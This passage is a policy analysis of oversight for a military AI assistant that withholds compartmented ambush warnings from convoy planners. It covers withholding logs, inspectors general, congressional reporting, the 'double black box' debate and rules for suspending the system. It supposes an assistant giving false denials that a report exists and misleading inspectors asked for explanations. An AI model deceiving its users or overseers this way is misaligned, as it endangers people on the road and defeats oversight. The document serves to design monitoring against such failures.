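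A compromise is to have an officer make the decision in advance. When the ambush report arrives, an officer in H writes a sentence such as "Stop and do not use route B today", and the software sends it if nobody answers an alert within five minutes. If only one person could have supplied the warning, the officer may forbid automatic release, but a more senior officer should have to agree. Having an officer decide is also safer legally, because "designee" in the executive order almost certainly means a person.

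### What a withholding record must contain

After an ambush, investigators will need to know what the planner asked, what the assistant answered and who had the missing report. The log in the sample contract shows that the system withheld something, but not whether anyone tried to warn the convoy. A full record needs four parts, each for different readers.

| Part | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
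| Conversation | The question, the exact answer and notice, the time, and the user's role and access that day | The user, the user's commander and inspectors |
| System | The model version, hidden instructions and filters, and a list of documents that the software passed to the model | Engineers, cleared vendor staff and inspectors with the necessary access |
| Match | The restricted report's reference number, the rule that kept it back, and how it bears on the question | People read into H whose job is to review these records |
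| Decision | Who received the alert and when, what they released or why they refused, and what happened on the road | The same people in H, and any senior officer who had to approve a refusal |

The match should contain a reference number rather than a copy of the report, so that a stolen log doesn't reveal the agent's own words. The log would still be very sensitive, because even a count of matches can be secret. If matches for one valley jump from none to 15 on a Tuesday, a reader can guess that the army gained a source there on Monday. The match and decision records should therefore stay inside H under its label. Access to them should also be logged, because a spy like Robert Hanssen would look there first.

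Some commercial systems erase each exchange when the session ends, which protects secrets but also destroys evidence. By contrast, the Army memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) treats some AI prompts and content as government records, which system owners must maintain and be able to retrieve for Freedom of Information Act requests.

A driver's family might still be unable to get the log. The executive order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Knight Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for records on whether agencies had met their duty to warn him. Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* reports that the two groups obtained about 20 documents on the general policy. The CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI would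 not say whether they had any records about Khashoggi. Government staff have to check the records for what an assistant withheld, because the public probably won't be able to learn it from them.

### Who can discover improper withholding

The program security officer for H is closest to the evidence, but that officer's main job is preventing leaks, so a log full of withheld warnings may look like success. Cleared vendor staff, such as OpenAI's engineers, may notice that a model gives evasive answers without being allowed to see what it is withholding. An intelligence officer who has already read the ambush report, and is told by the assistant that there isn't one, is most likely to catch a false denial. The screen should give that officer a simple way to flag it.

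Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, can demand records and interview staff. To protect national security, the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. ISOO can also carry out reviews and consider complaints. For special access programs, the executive order lets an agency head give access to only ISOO's director and one other ISOO employee, or to only the director for the most sensitive programs.

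Reporting to Congress has a similar exception. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Pentagon reports on its special access programs each year to the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees of both houses. If the Secretary decides that including certain information would harm national security, the Secretary can instead give it to the chair and senior minority member of each panel, eight people in all. They would have little chance of discovering that an assistant misled its users unless somebody told them. According to PolicyRisk, a 2025 Senate bill would have had two inspectors general jointly review special access programs and similar intelligence programs, but no such section appears in the contents of the act Congress passed.

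Anyone who finds a problem needs a lawful way to report it. Intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The inspector general can then pass it on towards the intelligence committees. Employees and contractors can also approach the committees directly, but must first get instructions for doing so securely. Waiting for those instructions can stall a complaint. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would give inspectors general seven days to provide the instructions. ODNI's Directive 120 covers whistleblower protection.

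These channels suit a pattern of deception better than a dispute over one report. If an official meets the normal conditions for access and someone still wants to restrict the information, under the regulations an unresolved disagreement goes to ISOO's director or the Director of National Intelligence. For a special access program, it goes to an official with the authority to create such programs. None of these routes is fast enough to get information to a convoy in time.

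### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that AI will make this kind of oversight harder across national security. The article summarises the argument of a 2025 book. Secrecy is the first black box, since it already keeps most people from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. AI adds a second inside it, because even the officials who use a model often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. Lawyers then struggle to judge whether its use is legal, and Congress may not know which incidents to investigate.

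Need-to-know rules make the problem worse for the convoy assistant, because an official who has a Top Secret clearance but hasn't been read into H may be unable to tell whether an omission was lawful, accidental or deceptive. The log would help, provided somebody independent can read it.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, or at least to require reports. Other proposals include a joint committee with permanent expert staff, an interagency review process, and an independent oversight board with access to classified information. Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies will act as checks, because the government needs their cooperation.

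Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Rules for notifying Congress are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce a vast number of outputs, which members and their staff may lack the expertise to judge. Public explanations of how the military uses AI could be boilerplate. Patel also sees little chance of restraint from companies pressing the government to buy AI.

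The objection about notification is weaker for withholding than for most uses of AI, because the log records separate events that an agency can count. Congress could require notice of every confirmed false denial and every death that followed a withheld warning. Events since the review also complicate the point about companies. Anthropic did refuse two uses of its model, but the Pentagon replaced it within months. A company's refusal is a poor check if the government can easily find another supplier.

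*Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a Higher Education Whisperer blog post about a talk by Deeks, objects that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. That would help, but a model that misled the planner might also mislead an inspector who asked for an explanation. The list of documents that the software passed to the model is better evidence, because the model did not write it.

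Patel would strengthen existing oversight. Agencies' chief AI officers are supposed to both promote AI and ensure its safety, and Patel suggests separating the two jobs. Patel also wants unclassified summaries of the inventories of high-impact AI that an October 2024 presidential memorandum required. That memorandum may no longer be a secure basis for such summaries. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports on a newer directive that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies. The Senate's 2027 bill would help more directly by requiring reports to the intelligence committees before agencies deploy a novel use of AI. It would also require a review of how agencies control what information AI agents can access.

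### When to suspend the system

An agency should decide before deployment what would make it switch the assistant off, because thousands of people will depend on the assistant afterwards. The official who can switch it off should not work for the office that is judged on how many people use AI.

| Sign | First step | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed false denial to an authorised user | Stop all answers about threats | Find the cause, fix it and repeat the false-denial test |
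| A compartmented fact in an answer to someone not read in | Stop the assistant and report the leak | Complete the security inquiry and trace every copy |
| Notices missing more often when there is, or isn't, a restricted report | Stop all answers about threats | Show that the notice appears on every answer |
| A test alert that reaches no officer in time | Send every route to an officer by hand | Pass repeated alert drills, including at night |
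| Missing or altered withholding records | Stop the assistant and preserve what remains | Have an inspector establish who or what changed them |
| A vendor's undisclosed change to a filter or instruction | Return to the last approved version | Test the new version |

The first rule is strict. Suppose intelligence officers ask 20 questions a week for which the assistant has a relevant restricted report. Even if its false-denial rate were only 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one in a year would be

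1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 65%

In about two years out of three, an agency would therefore have to suspend a system that had passed its tests. That is reasonable if the suspension is short and covers only answers about threats, since one false denial may be the first visible case of many. Reviewers should first check the log to rule out a failed search.

Suspending the assistant can also leak information, because if it stops answering only about route B, everyone will wonder what happened there. The agency should stop the same functions for every user in the region, give the same brief explanation each time, and hold occasional drills so that a stoppage doesn't always mean a real fault. Planners will also need the deconfliction officer's telephone number on paper.
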